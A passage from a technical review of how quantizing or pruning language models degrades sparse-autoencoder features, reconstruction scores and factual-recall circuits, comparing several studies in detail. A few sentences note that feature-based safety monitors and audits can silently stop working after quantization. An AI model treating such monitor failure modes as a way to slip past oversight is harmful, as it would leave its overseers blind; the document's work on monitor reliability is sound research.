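| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | 0% | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | 1.0% | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | 12.6% | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | 37.7% | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 8 bits nearly all features survive. At 6 bits about half of Gemma's active features fall below 0.9, but none falls below 0.5, so rounding has degraded them without destroying them. At 4 bits more than half are damaged. Comparing the quantized weights with the originals gives little indication of this damage. Gemma's weights still have an average cosine similarity of 0.999 with the originals at 6 bits, and 0.98 even at 4 bits.

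The paper's title refers to the 7-bit and 6-bit rows for Gemma. Duan measured the perplexities in the table on separate blocks of 256 tokens, so the model starts each block without context. Duan also measured perplexity with overlapping windows of 2,048 tokens. At 7 bits, perplexity improved by 5.6% with blocks and 6.5% with windows, while 18.7% of the active features degraded. At 6 bits, it worsened by 4.0% with blocks but improved by 3.5% with windows. The 7-bit improvement appeared in all five random samples of text. Duan suggests that slight rounding may act as a mild regularizer but did not test this.

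*RDQ* (2026), however, compared six quantization methods at 3 and 4 bits and found a correlation of 0.999 between total drift in the residual stream and the logarithm of perplexity. The two results can both be right. Drift and perplexity rise together over a wide range of damage, as they do in the lower rows of the table. But total drift does not show which features have changed, and a perplexity change of a few percent is weak evidence of whether a particular feature is still reliable.

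### Which features fail

The best single predictor of survival was a feature's peak activation, the highest value it reached anywhere in the text. At 6 bits, 13% of the features in Pythia's lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 96% in the highest quarter. In Gemma the figures were 5% and 92%. Duan's explanation is that rounding adds noise to strong and weak features alike, but a strong feature's signal is much larger than the noise.

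A logistic regression predicted which features survived at 6 bits from four measurements of the 16-bit model: how rarely a feature fires, its average activation, its peak activation, and the ratio of peak to average. Given one feature that survived and one that did not, it ranked the survivor higher 92% of the time in Pythia and 97% in Gemma. Its individual weights are hard to interpret because the logarithm of the ratio is the logarithm of the peak minus that of the average.

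This makes it possible to estimate which features are at risk before quantizing the model. But the peaks were measured on Wikipedia text. A feature for requests to build a weapon might hardly fire there, so it would look weak or fall below the one-in-a-thousand cut and be left out of the analysis. A safety audit would need to measure peaks on text that triggers the features it relies on.

In both models, features that fired frequently failed more than rare, specialized ones. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, had already found the same pattern under pruning, which sets some weights to zero. They trained new SAEs on pruned models and compared their features with those of SAEs trained on the original models. In Gemma 3 1B with 30% of its weights removed, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth.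 Training could account for part of that gap. A feature that rarely fires receives few updates, so if both SAEs started from the same random values, it may have stayed close to the same starting direction in both. This explanation can't apply to Duan's result, because Duan's SAEs were never retrained.

Duan also compared rounding with pruning by zeroing the smallest weights in each matrix until perplexity roughly matched that of the 6-bit copy. This took 17.5% of the weights in Pythia and 16.25% in Gemma. Of the features that failed to survive at least one of the two treatments, 86% in Pythia and 79% in Gemma failed to survive both. Random sets of the same sizes would overlap by about 24% and 37%. In Gemma, 61.4% of features did not survive pruning, compared with 48.7% for rounding. Together with the 79% overlap, these figures imply that nearly every feature that failed to survive rounding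 also failed to survive pruning.

Coarse quantization resembles pruning in that it also rounds the smallest weights to zero. Even so, the overlap in fragile features suggests that fragility depends mostly on the feature and much less on the compression method, which is a reason to take the pruning literature seriously here.

### How much depends on the set-up

Sampling error is small, and other choices affect the results much more. Every feature scored 1 when Duan compared the 16-bit Pythia with itself. Three random samples of text gave 6-bit survival rates between 63.0% and 64.4%.

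**The threshold.** Moving the cut-off changes the 6-bit survival rate in Pythia considerably.

| Survival threshold | Noise variance relative to signal | Pythia features surviving at 6 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 56% | 80.1% |
| 0.85 | 38% | 73.1% |
| 0.90 | 23% | 62.4% |
| 0.95 | 11% | 44.4% |

The Gemma figure is probably at least as sensitive to the choice of threshold. The median correlation at 6 bits was 0.903, so about half the features fall below the 0.9 threshold and count as failures, even though the typical feature is still highly correlated with its original.

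At layer 2 of Pythia, 99.95% of active features survived 6-bit rounding and 94.7% survived 5-bit rounding. At layer 4, the figures were 62.4% and 38.0%. Survival fell at both layers as bit width decreased, and Duan presents the results from a second layer as a sign that the finding is general. But far fewer features survived at layer 4, so a single survival rate can't describe a whole model. Each layer adds its own rounding error to the residual stream, so later layers accumulate more of it. In *RDQ*, the drift caused by 3-bit RTN likewise grew steeply with depth. The two Pythia layers also have different SAEs with different features, so depth may not be the only cause.

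**The quantizer.** Developers rarely deploy plain RTN with one scale per channel at 4 bits, and the 4-bit methods they usually choose raise perplexity much less. *Float8@2bits* (2026) reports that NF4 and HQQ, with one scale for every 64 weights, raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B by 3 to 4%, from 5.47 to 5.65 and 5.68. The perplexity of Duan's 4-bit Gemma rose by 46%. Some of this difference may be due to Llama-2-7B's larger size, but the 4-bit row of the sweep should not be used to predict how an ordinary 4-bit download will perform.

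Google's own quantized models differ even more from Duan's. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google fine-tuned the quantized versions with quantization-aware training, typically for 5,000 steps, using the original model's output probabilities as the target. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes one format in which blocks of weights share a scale and another, for mobile devices, that mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations. Fine-tuning could restore features that rounding had degraded, or it could change how the model represents them while keeping the outputs the same. Duan's experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

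For stored activations, the rounding scheme can matter a lot even at a fixed number of bits. When Yeung rounded GPT-2's activations to 4 bits with one scale per token, only 36.7% of features kept a correlation above 0.9 in an unchanged SAE. Standardizing each channel first (subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation) and then applying a fixed rotation raised this to 100.0% for the same number of bytes, because the channels with outliers no longer set the scale for the rest. These figures don't carry over directly to weight rounding, where errors accumulate from layer to layer.

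### Why Gemma's perplexity looks wrong

Before any rounding, Duan's Gemma-2-2B has a WikiText-2 perplexity of 459 when measured in blocks and 46 when measured with overlapping windows. Published values for similar models on this benchmark are far lower. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) lists 8.5 to 8.9 for quantized copies of Gemma 2B, apparently the first-generation model, at the highest bit width tested.

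Borobia and colleagues also report an anomalously high score, 410 for their unpruned Gemma 2 2B, which they attribute to their short context of 256 tokens. The short context can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Llama 3.2 1B scored 17.7 in the same study, and Duan's figure stayed at 46 even with windows of 2,048 tokens.

A missing start-of-text token is one possible explanation. In *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, saishf pointed out that Gemma 2 did surprisingly badly on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. The leaderboard's staff replied that the most likely cause was evaluating the models without that token. Duan doesn't report whether the texts had one, so this remains a guess.

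The anomaly matters because the main claim rests on small changes in perplexity. A model that predicts text this badly is not working normally, and a slight change to its weights may help or hurt by accident. Gemma's improved perplexity after rounding is therefore weak evidence about Gemma in ordinary use. If the same fault affected the activations that went into the SAE, the survival rates are also in doubt.

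The Pythia results support a weaker version of the claim. Rounding never improved Pythia's perplexity, but at 7 bits it raised perplexity by only 2.3% while degrading 13.7% of the active features. Someone who checked only perplexity would probably have accepted the 7-bit model.

### Using the original SAE on a pruned model

An SAE can remain useful even when its features degrade. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the targeted weights from GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B with Wanda, a pruning method that keeps a small weight if it multiplies large activations. They then compared the original SAE with a new one trained on the pruned model.

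For Gemma's residual stream at layer 12, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's activations, and the new one explained 88.3%. The gap was wider for the MLP output, at 63.1% and 75.0%. Those MLP figures may not be comparable, because the table lists the model's loss without an SAE as 5.06 in one case and 3.13 in the other, when it should be the same in both.

Gupte and colleagues also used RAVEL, which tests whether changing a few SAE features can alter one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without altering the others. In the residual stream, the new SAE scored higher on all three attributes of cities, while the original scored higher on all three attributes of Nobel laureates.

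For many purposes, then, retraining the SAE would bring little benefit. But every SAE in this comparison ran on the pruned model, so the scores don't measure how much worse the original SAE performed after pruning.

Borobia and colleagues did measure that loss. In the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, the original SAE's FVU was 0.267 before pruning and 0.373 after Wanda had removed half the weights. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 0.533. The absolute values depend on the set-up, since Gupte and colleagues' 86.7% explained variance corresponds to an FVU of only 0.133 for the same model, layer, pruning method and sparsity. A low FVU also doesn't guarantee that the model still works. In Gemma 3 1B, FVU was only 0.024 when pruning had driven perplexity to 34,020.

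The choice of pruning method made an even larger difference to individual features. After Wanda pruned 30% of Gemma 2 2B's weights, 79.4% of the original features had a match in a newly trained SAE, compared with 21.3% when the smallest weights were removed instead. Duan did not test GPTQ or AWQ, quantizers that take activations into account and might likewise preserve more features than RTN.

Match rates between separately trained SAEs are not comparable with Duan's survival rates. In Yeung's experiments, storing GPT-2's activations in 16 bits instead of 32 left every active feature above 0.9 in an unchanged SAE. But when Yeung trained a new SAE on the 16-bit copies, with the same random seed and text order, only 60.6% of the features reappeared. When the only change was to one stored value in a million, by the smallest possible step, 70.5% reappeared. Unstable training therefore explains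 much of what a new SAE fails to recover. Duan's fixed SAE is the more relevant test for someone who wants to run an existing SAE on a quantized model.

### Survival and causal importance

Duan did not test whether the degraded features matter to the model, and names this as the next step. Correlation measures how closely a feature's activations match before and after rounding, but the feature's influence on the output also depends on whether later layers use that direction. A feature can therefore have almost no effect on the output even if it is perfectly preserved, and a small error in another feature can change the answer.

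Borobia and colleagues tested whether the features that best survive pruning also have more influence on the model's predictions. They compared the 100 features whose directions matched most closely after pruning with the 100 that matched least. For each feature, they passed the activations through the SAE, set that feature to zero, put the reconstruction back into the model, and measured how far the prediction at the last token shifted. Averaged over 64 prompts, the shifts for the two groups differed by at most 1.2%. In the unpruned Gemma 2 2B, for example, they were 0.907 for the well-matched features and 0.896 for the others. The researchers conclude that how well a feature's direction survives pruning does not predict its causal importance.

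This experiment gives little support to that conclusion, though it is plausible. Putting an SAE's reconstruction into the model changes the prediction even if no feature is set to zero, because the reconstruction is imperfect. These SAEs failed to capture about 41% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations. Each used 64 of its 18,432 features on any one token, so a typical feature was already zero on more than 99% of tokens, and setting it to zero there changed nothing. If the comparison was with the model's ordinary output, as the description suggests, reconstruction error probably accounted for most of every measured change, and the two groups would look alike whatever their features did.

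Yeung avoided this problem by subtracting only one feature's contribution from GPT-2's residual stream. For each of 300 features, Yeung found the best match in an SAE trained on compressed activations, removed first one and then the other from the same model, and compared the changes in next-token predictions. A pair counted as having the same effect if those changes had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

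| How the second SAE's training differed | Matches with the same effect, all features | Matches with the same effect, among pairs correlated above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One value in a million changed slightly | 79.7% | 94.5% |
| 16-bit activations | 68.0% | 89.5% |
| 4-bit, each channel standardized | 38.7% | 73.3% |
| 4-bit, one scale per token | 12.7% | 46.8% |

Pairs with higher correlations tended to have more similar effects, but a high correlation did not guarantee the same effect. In the last row, fewer than half of the pairs that passed the 0.9 threshold had the same effect on the output. These are pairs of features from two SAEs, tested in one unquantized model, whereas Duan followed the same feature through two versions of a model. The missing experiment is to remove or amplify one fixed feature direction in both the 16-bit and the quantized Gemma and compare the effects.

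### Quantizing the SAE instead of the model

Researchers can also compress the SAE itself, which is a large network. When Gupte and colleagues zeroed a quarter of the original SAE's weights, it still explained 86.7% of the variance in pruned Gemma's residual stream. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire, of the interpretability company Goodfire, trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B at various precisions. Storing the SAE's weights in 16 bits or multiplying matrices in 8 bits barely affected quality. The optimizer's running averages, which guide each update to the weights, were more sensitive to low precision. With those in 8 bits, the SAEs scored normally on a benchmark of 113 classification tasks, but on Gemma their reconstruction error at the first token of a sequence, where activations are unusually large, was 23 times that of a full-precision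 SAE. Rounding the averages up or down at random, so that the errors cancel over many steps, reduced this to 2.1 times without using more memory.

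## Why reconstruction scores can stay flat: Gemma 3 at 8 and 4 bits

Duan tracked individual features and found heavy losses at 4 bits. A 2026 LessWrong post, *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, used a single score for the whole SAE and found almost no change. The post concludes that an SAE trained on a 16-bit model can be reused on quantized copies.

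The experiment used bitsandbytes to quantize two Google models, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, to 8 bits with LLM.int8() and to 4 bits with NF4. Google's pretrained SAEs then reconstructed the residual stream at layer 17 of the 4B model and layer 24 of the 12B model. The table shows each SAE's FVU and the change in cross-entropy, the average prediction loss, whose exponential is perplexity.

| Model | Precision | Change in cross-entropy | FVU |
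|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16-bit | – | 0.0035 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8-bit | +0.55% | 0.0038 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4-bit | +1.99% | 0.0038 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16-bit | – | 0.0042 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8-bit | −0.30% | 0.0041 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4-bit | +2.69% | 0.0044 |

The same change is a smaller percentage of cross-entropy than of perplexity. If a model's cross-entropy is 2.5, a 2% rise adds 0.05 and raises perplexity by about 5%. That is still far less than the rise in Duan's 4-bit Gemma-2-2B. The FVU figures come from 200,000 tokens, and using 500,000 changed them by no more than 0.0001.

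A flat FVU would mean little if rounding had barely changed the activations. The author ran a noise-floor check by dividing the change that rounding caused in the activations by the SAE's reconstruction error on the 16-bit model. The ratios ranged from about 1.10 to 1.87, so the change was larger than the SAE's usual error. The author takes this to mean that the SAE reconstructed the activations well despite a real change in them, and that developers need not train a new SAE for every level of quantization. The author adds that good reconstruction is necessary for identifying features but doesn't prove that the SAE has identified them, and proposes comparing the features themselves as the next step.

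### Rebuilding an activation is not the same as keeping its features

In the quantized model, FVU compares the SAE's output with the quantized model's own activations. If x′ is such an activation, x̂′ the SAE's reconstruction of it and x̄′ the average activation, then

FVU = E‖x′ − x̂′‖² / E‖x′ − x̄′‖²

where E is the average over tokens. The activation of the 16-bit model appears nowhere in the formula. Suppose that on some token the 16-bit model has feature A at strength 10 and feature B at strength 1. In the quantized model B has disappeared, and an unrelated feature C has strength 1 instead. If the SAE's dictionary contains all three, it can rebuild both activations perfectly, and FVU is zero both times. A monitor that relied on B has stopped working all the same.

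The noise-floor check is evidence that quantization changed the strengths of the SAE's features. The SAE's constant and feature directions are fixed, so its output can follow a shifted activation only if the feature strengths change. If they had stayed the same and the rounding error were unrelated to the SAE's existing error, the two errors would have added up and FVU would have more than doubled. At 4 bits it rose by only 9% in the smaller model and 5% in the larger. The strengths must therefore have changed, but FVU can't show whether the same features fired a little more or less strongly or whether different ones fired.

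The flat scores therefore don't contradict Duan's result that only 12.4% of active features survived in 4-bit Gemma-2-2B. The two experiments also used different models and layers, and Duan used RTN, which is much cruder than NF4. At 8 bits the results are largely consistent, because Duan found that nearly all features survived.

### How one direction can dominate the score

Massive activations cause a second weakness in FVU. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten open models and looked at the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. Massive activations are so large that this direction accounted for roughly 70 to 99.9% of the variance. Delisle and Tan call the rest "content variance".

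If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance, the total score is a weighted average:

FVU = w × FVU(dominant) + (1 − w) × FVU(content)

The SAEs rebuilt the dominant direction almost perfectly, and it contributed less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term gives

FVU(content) ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction accounts for 99.888% of the variance (w), which leaves a fraction of 0.00112 for all other directions. The SAE's FVU is 0.00037, so it explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses about a third of the variance outside the dominant direction (0.00037 / 0.00112 = 0.33).

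| Model | Share in dominant direction (w) | FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.58% | 0.0467 | 0.208 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 0.0667 | 0.217 |

The Qwen SAE's FVU is about 1/180 that of the Gemma-2-9B SAE, but its content FVU is the worst of the five SAEs.

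The length of the text chunks can also change the score. Delisle and Tan evaluated a published SAE for Pythia-160M on chunks of 128 tokens and again on chunks of 2,049. FVU rose about fivefold, from 0.024 to 0.119, even though content FVU fell slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178. Meanwhile, w dropped from 88% to 33%, presumably because longer chunks contain proportionally fewer first tokens, where massive activations often occur.

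### Why the most important features fail to recur

Researchers often rank an SAE's features by importance, meaning how much ablating each one worsens the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each model, changing only the random seed, and counted a feature as recurring if another run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most important features failed to recur in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. Qwen-2.5-7B and three of the four Pythia models gave similar results.

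The reason is that an SAE can build the dominant direction in many ways. Call that direction v, and let u be any direction at right angles to it. The two features

½v + (√3/2)u and ½v − (√3/2)u

each have length 1 and add up to exactly v. A pair built on a different u works equally well, and these SAEs' training objective limits how many features fire but not how strongly. Each training run therefore settles on its own set.

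Removing one feature of the pair leaves the other's u component with nothing to cancel it. The activation then shifts in a direction unrelated to the text, which makes predictions much worse and the feature look important. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature outside the dominant direction, and this reproduced 88 to 100% of the average damage.

The correction subtracts the dominant direction from each activation, trains the SAE on what remains, and adds the direction back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recur rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, content FVU fell from 0.330 to 0.218, and running the model on the SAE's reconstructions raised cross-entropy by 44% less than before. In the other models, content FVU improved by only 0.8 to 4.9%.

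A variant that takes less compute keeps the existing SAE and drops from the ranking any features that point partly along the dominant direction. This removes at most 4% of the features, and 77.5 to 96% of the new top 50 recur. The filtered ranking is also more useful for interventions. Delisle and Tan tried to switch Pythia-1.4B's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 features. They never succeeded with the original ranking, but succeeded 32% of the time with the filtered one.

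Neither version makes SAE training stable in general. Across the whole dictionary, between 44 and 68% of features recur with or without the correction.

Delisle and Tan did not test quantized models, but their result adds to Yeung's evidence that retraining an SAE can by itself make features disappear. The features that look most important can be the most likely to disappear. The risk depends on the model. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where the dominant direction is weaker, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred without any correction.

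### Applying the formula to Gemma 3

The correction for Gemma 3 depends on which SAEs the LessWrong author used. They were very likely Google's official SAEs for Gemma 3, which *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes. The post mentions only the official pretrained SAEs, loaded through the software library SAELens, and Google's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* gives instructions for loading the suite with that library. *Gemma Scope 2* also lists, for each model, four layers with an especially wide choice of SAEs, and layers 17 and 24 are the halfway points in two of those lists.

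For Gemma Scope 2, Delisle and Tan report a content FVU about 2.1 times the total FVU. Multiplying the post's scores by 2.1 gives content FVUs of 0.007 to 0.009, so the SAEs would leave less than 1% of the content variance unexplained. That is hard to believe, because the factor of 2.1 is a median over twelve SAEs for a smaller model, Gemma 3 1B, and those SAEs left 11 to 36% unexplained. Their total FVUs were 0.05 to 0.26, more than ten times the post's scores.

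The gap could exist because the evaluations treat the start-of-text token differently. Delisle and Tan left out start, end and padding tokens when they measured these SAEs, as did McDougall and colleagues in their own evaluation. The post does not say whether its FVU includes them. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations in Gemma 3 1B, 4B and 12B persist without the start token but are much smaller. In Gemma-2-2B, Delisle and Tan found that leaving out special tokens reduced w from 77% to 15%. The post's low scores might also come from a different formula, since dividing by the activations' total squared length instead of their variance would make FVU smaller.

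Solving the formula for w gives a rough estimate, which depends on an assumed content FVU and appears in neither the post nor Delisle and Tan. If the SAE for Gemma 3 4B misses 25% of the content variance, about as much as the best SAE that Delisle and Tan tested in the middle of Gemma 3 1B, then an FVU of 0.0035 requires 1 − w to be 0.014. The dominant direction would hold 98.6% of the variance, and the right factor would be about 70 instead of 2.1.

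On this assumption, the SAE is far less accurate than it appears from the post's scores. If quantization leaves w unchanged, the same factor multiplies both scores, so content FVU would rise only from 25% to about 27% at 4 bits. But if w rose from 98.6% to 98.9%, the 4-bit content FVU would be about 35%, and most of the loss would not show in the total score.

The noise-floor check becomes harder to interpret. If its ratios of 1.10 to 1.87 compare squared sizes, and the disturbance lay entirely outside the dominant direction, rounding would have added noise equal to roughly 28 to 47% of the content variance. In the simple noise model used earlier for Duan's scores, noise above 23% lowers a feature's correlation to below 0.9. A typical feature could then count as degraded while FVU stayed flat.

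But quantization may instead have mainly changed the size of the massive activations. The SAE could reproduce that change by adjusting the few features that represent them, leaving the others almost intact. This explanation is more plausible at 8 bits, given how well features survived in Duan's experiment. At 4 bits, the published numbers fit either explanation.

An experiment could decide between them by repeating Duan's feature-by-feature comparison on the 16-bit and NF4 versions of Gemma 3, leaving out the start token. Content FVU and the size of the disturbance outside the dominant direction would show how much the massive activations had affected the original scores. If most features kept a correlation above 0.9 at 4 bits, the optimistic reading would hold for individual features as well as for reconstruction. If many correlations fell while content FVU stayed flat, the SAE would be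 rebuilding the quantized activations from a different mix of features, and anyone using particular features as a monitor would have to retest them on the quantized model.

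## Factual recall at 4 and 2 bits: attention, neurons and information flow

SAE scores describe a model's activations, but they don't show whether its attention heads and neurons still work the same way after quantization. Factual recall allows a more direct test, because each question has one right answer and earlier interpretability work has located the token where models retrieve it. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Chenxi Zhou, Pengfei Cao and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences use this test to argue that failures at 4 bits and 2 bits differ in kind, not only in severity. In their account, the components still work at 4 bits but on less precise signals ("signal degradation"), while at 2 bits the components themselves stop working ("computation collapse").

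### Facts kept and facts lost

The researchers mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B, with further checks on Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They quantized Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ, using one scale per 128 weights and calibrating on 128 passages of web text. The questions came from Pararel, a dataset covering 39 types of fact, such as birthplaces and professions. Each question is a sentence without its last word, for example "The capital of France is". Because the sentences share a fixed structure, the researchers could compare the same position, such as the last token of the subject, across thousands of facts.

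The analysis covers only the facts that each model got right at 16 bits, grouped by whether its 4-bit copy still got them right.

| Model | Correct at 16 bits | Kept at 4 bits | Lost at 4 bits | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7,777 | 5,661 | 2,116 | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,055 | 3,558 | 497 | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 4,294 | 3,787 | 507 | 12% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6,375 | 5,601 | 774 | 12% |

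Without this split, the many facts that survive would hide what goes wrong with the others. Both quantized models fail on the lost facts, so these facts also allow a fair comparison with the 2-bit model, which gets essentially everything wrong.

Whether a fact is lost at 4 bits depends partly on the quantizer. With AWQ, the other quantizer in the study, Llama still answered 28% of its lost facts correctly at 4 bits. Rounding errors also depend heavily on the text. *SPEAR* (2026) compared the hidden states of 16-bit and 4-bit models on nine texts, using three Llama models and three quantizers. In every combination of model and quantizer, the cosine similarity was more than 0.2 lower on the worst text than on the best for at least a quarter of token positions. The model may therefore fail to recall some facts because of the sentence around them, and a different wording might recover them.

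When the 4-bit model gets a fact wrong, the right answer is usually still among its top five candidates. At 2 bits, the right answer falls to a rank in the thousands, and the model produces common words such as "the".

### Following the answer through the layers

The researchers first used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model ended there. For facts the 4-bit model still recalls, the right answer's probability rises across the layers almost as it does in the 16-bit model. For facts it has lost, the probability still rises in the middle and late layers, but less, and another word becomes more likely. In the 2-bit model, the right answer's probability stays near zero in every layer.

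The logit lens can miss an answer that the model represents in another form, so the researchers next ran a causal test. They copied the residual-stream vector for one token at one layer from the 16-bit model into the quantized model, then ran the remaining quantized layers. In the 4-bit model, patching the last token of the subject in an early layer strongly raised the probability of the right answer, so the later layers could still use the 16-bit vector. In the 2-bit model, patching the subject had no visible effect.

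In another test that supports this result, the researchers kept the first few layers at 8 or 4 bits and quantized the rest to 2 bits. The activations' cosine similarity with the originals stayed above 0.9 until the first 2-bit layer, where it collapsed. This shows that 2-bit layers ruin even good input, so bad input can't be the only problem.

The researchers then set one vector at a time to zero and measured how far the right answer's probability fell. The 16-bit and 4-bit models both depended on the last subject token in the early layers, even for facts that the 4-bit model got wrong. The 2-bit model showed only a diffuse pattern, which the paper interprets as a breakdown of information processing. But the right answer already had almost no probability in that model, so zeroing a vector could hardly lower it further, even if some of the original pathway remained. Patching is therefore better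 evidence here.

### Attention: how focused, and on what

If a head spreads its attention over n tokens with weights p₁ to pₙ, its normalized entropy is

E = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ) / log₂ n

E is 1 when the head attends equally to every token and 0 when it attends to only one. With eight tokens and 90% of the weight on one, it is about 0.25.

Entropy doesn't show which token the head attends to, so the researchers also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the 16-bit pattern P and the quantized pattern Q:

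JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where M is the average of the two patterns and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the head in the example moved its 90% to a different token, its entropy would stay the same, but the JSD would be about 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

At 4 bits, entropy followed that of the 16-bit model from layer to layer and was only slightly higher. At 2 bits, entropy was high in every layer, and the divergence rose sharply. AWQ gave the same result, with 2-bit entropy above 0.80 in the middle and late layers.

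The agreement at 4 bits may largely reflect attention sinks, because the researchers averaged entropy over all heads. A few heads that retrieve facts could change a lot without moving the average much. This averaging is less of a problem for the 2-bit result, because entropy that high means few heads can still be concentrating on a sink or any other token.

The researchers also quantized one part of Llama at a time and tested it on the facts that the full 4-bit model had lost.

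| Only part quantized | Correct at 4 bits | Correct at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices | 89.7% | 48.9% |
| Attention output matrix | 88.6% | 41.5% |
| Value matrix | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| MLP gate and up matrices | 70.7% | 4.8% |
| MLP down matrix | 49.6% | 4.2% |

The query and key matrices determine where a head attends. With only these matrices at 2 bits, the model still got almost half of the facts right, about as many as with only the MLP down matrix at 4 bits. Much of the disrupted attention in the full 2-bit model probably comes from corrupted activations reaching the heads.

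Comparing the weights alone would have pointed to the wrong matrices. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) compared attention weights before and after quantization with llama.cpp and found the largest distortions at 3 and 2 bits in the query and key matrices. The studies used different quantizers, but the contrast suggests that the most distorted weights need not be the ones whose distortion harms the model most.

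### Neurons and activation directions

In Llama's MLP, each neuron multiplies two numbers:

neuron = SiLU(gate) × up

The SiLU function lets positive gate values through and shrinks most negative ones toward zero. If rounding changes the sign of a gate value, it can suppress a neuron that should be active or activate one that should be suppressed. The researchers counted these sign changes at the last subject token. They also compared the most active 1% of neurons in the two versions of the model using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one set.

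| Measure, on lost facts | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gates that change sign | few | over 30% |
| Jaccard index of the most active neurons | high | about 0.1 |
| Cosine similarity of MLP outputs | about 0.8 | near 0 |
| Similarity of the main activation directions | above 0.8 | near 0 |

A Jaccard index of 0.1 means the two sets share about 18% of their neurons. Two random sets would share 1% and have an index of 0.005, so some of the original selection remains at 2 bits. But too little remains to produce a useful output, and the output no longer resembles the original.

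With AWQ at 2 bits, nearly 80% of gates in the middle layers changed sign. If the new signs were unrelated to the old ones but the share of positive gates stayed the same, at most half would change. Random noise alone therefore can't explain the AWQ figure, which points to a systematic shift in the gate values.

The last row of the table compares whole sets of directions. At each layer, the researchers collected the activations for many facts and found the 50 directions that accounted for most of their squared size, more than 90% in total. If V and V′ hold these directions for the 16-bit and quantized models, the similarity is

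(1/50) × (σ₁² + … + σ₅₀²)

where the σ's are the singular values of VᵀV′. The result is 1 if both models use the same 50-dimensional space. Two random 50-dimensional spaces among Llama's 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.01, so at 2 bits the original directions are essentially gone.

A score above 0.8 at 4 bits shows that most of the main directions survive, but a particular weak feature may still be lost. The score is therefore compatible with the heavy losses that *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* reports at 4 bits.

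The researchers also compared the main directions of the rounding error with those of the original activations. The overlap was about 0.3 at 4 bits and 0.8 at 2 bits, and they conclude that 2-bit errors directly interfere with the model's main features. But the error is the quantized activation minus the original one, so if the quantized activations were all zero, the error would be the original activation with its sign reversed, and the overlap would be exactly 1. A high overlap is therefore expected once the original signal has disappeared, and it adds little to the direct comparison.

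### Repairs that work at 4 bits

To find where the damage begins, the researchers quantized each model from the first layer upward and kept the later layers at 16 bits. In Llama and Mistral, accuracy on the lost facts dropped sharply once the first few layers were quantized. In Qwen3 and Gemma 2, it fell gradually as quantization extended through the whole model.

To repair Llama and Mistral, they therefore kept the first two layers at 8 bits, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight across the model. In Qwen3 and Gemma 2, they instead protected the weights with the highest kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a distribution has, for an average of 4.1 bits. In a second step, they found the layer where the logit lens gave the most confident prediction and multiplied its logits by a factor between 2 and 9, depending on the model.

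| Model | Lost facts recovered by protection | With amplification added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 75.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2% | 79.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9% | 64.1% |

Part of the gain may come from how the researchers chose the facts. The unrepaired 4-bit model scores 0% on them by definition, so almost any other version would score higher, as AWQ's 28% shows. The table also doesn't show whether amplification makes the model lose facts it had kept. Even so, protecting two layers recovered far more of Llama's facts than switching to AWQ did, which fits the researchers' view that the later layers still work.

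At 2 bits, neither protecting layers nor EoRA restored the model. EoRA adds a small correction matrix to each quantized layer without retraining. The damage built up over several layers, although the researchers describe it as instantaneous and irreversible. With only the first layer at 2 bits, Llama still answered 65.5% of the kept facts. The share fell to 41.7% with two layers, 24.7% with three, 10.7% with four and 2.5% with six.

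### Why equal neuron counts prove little

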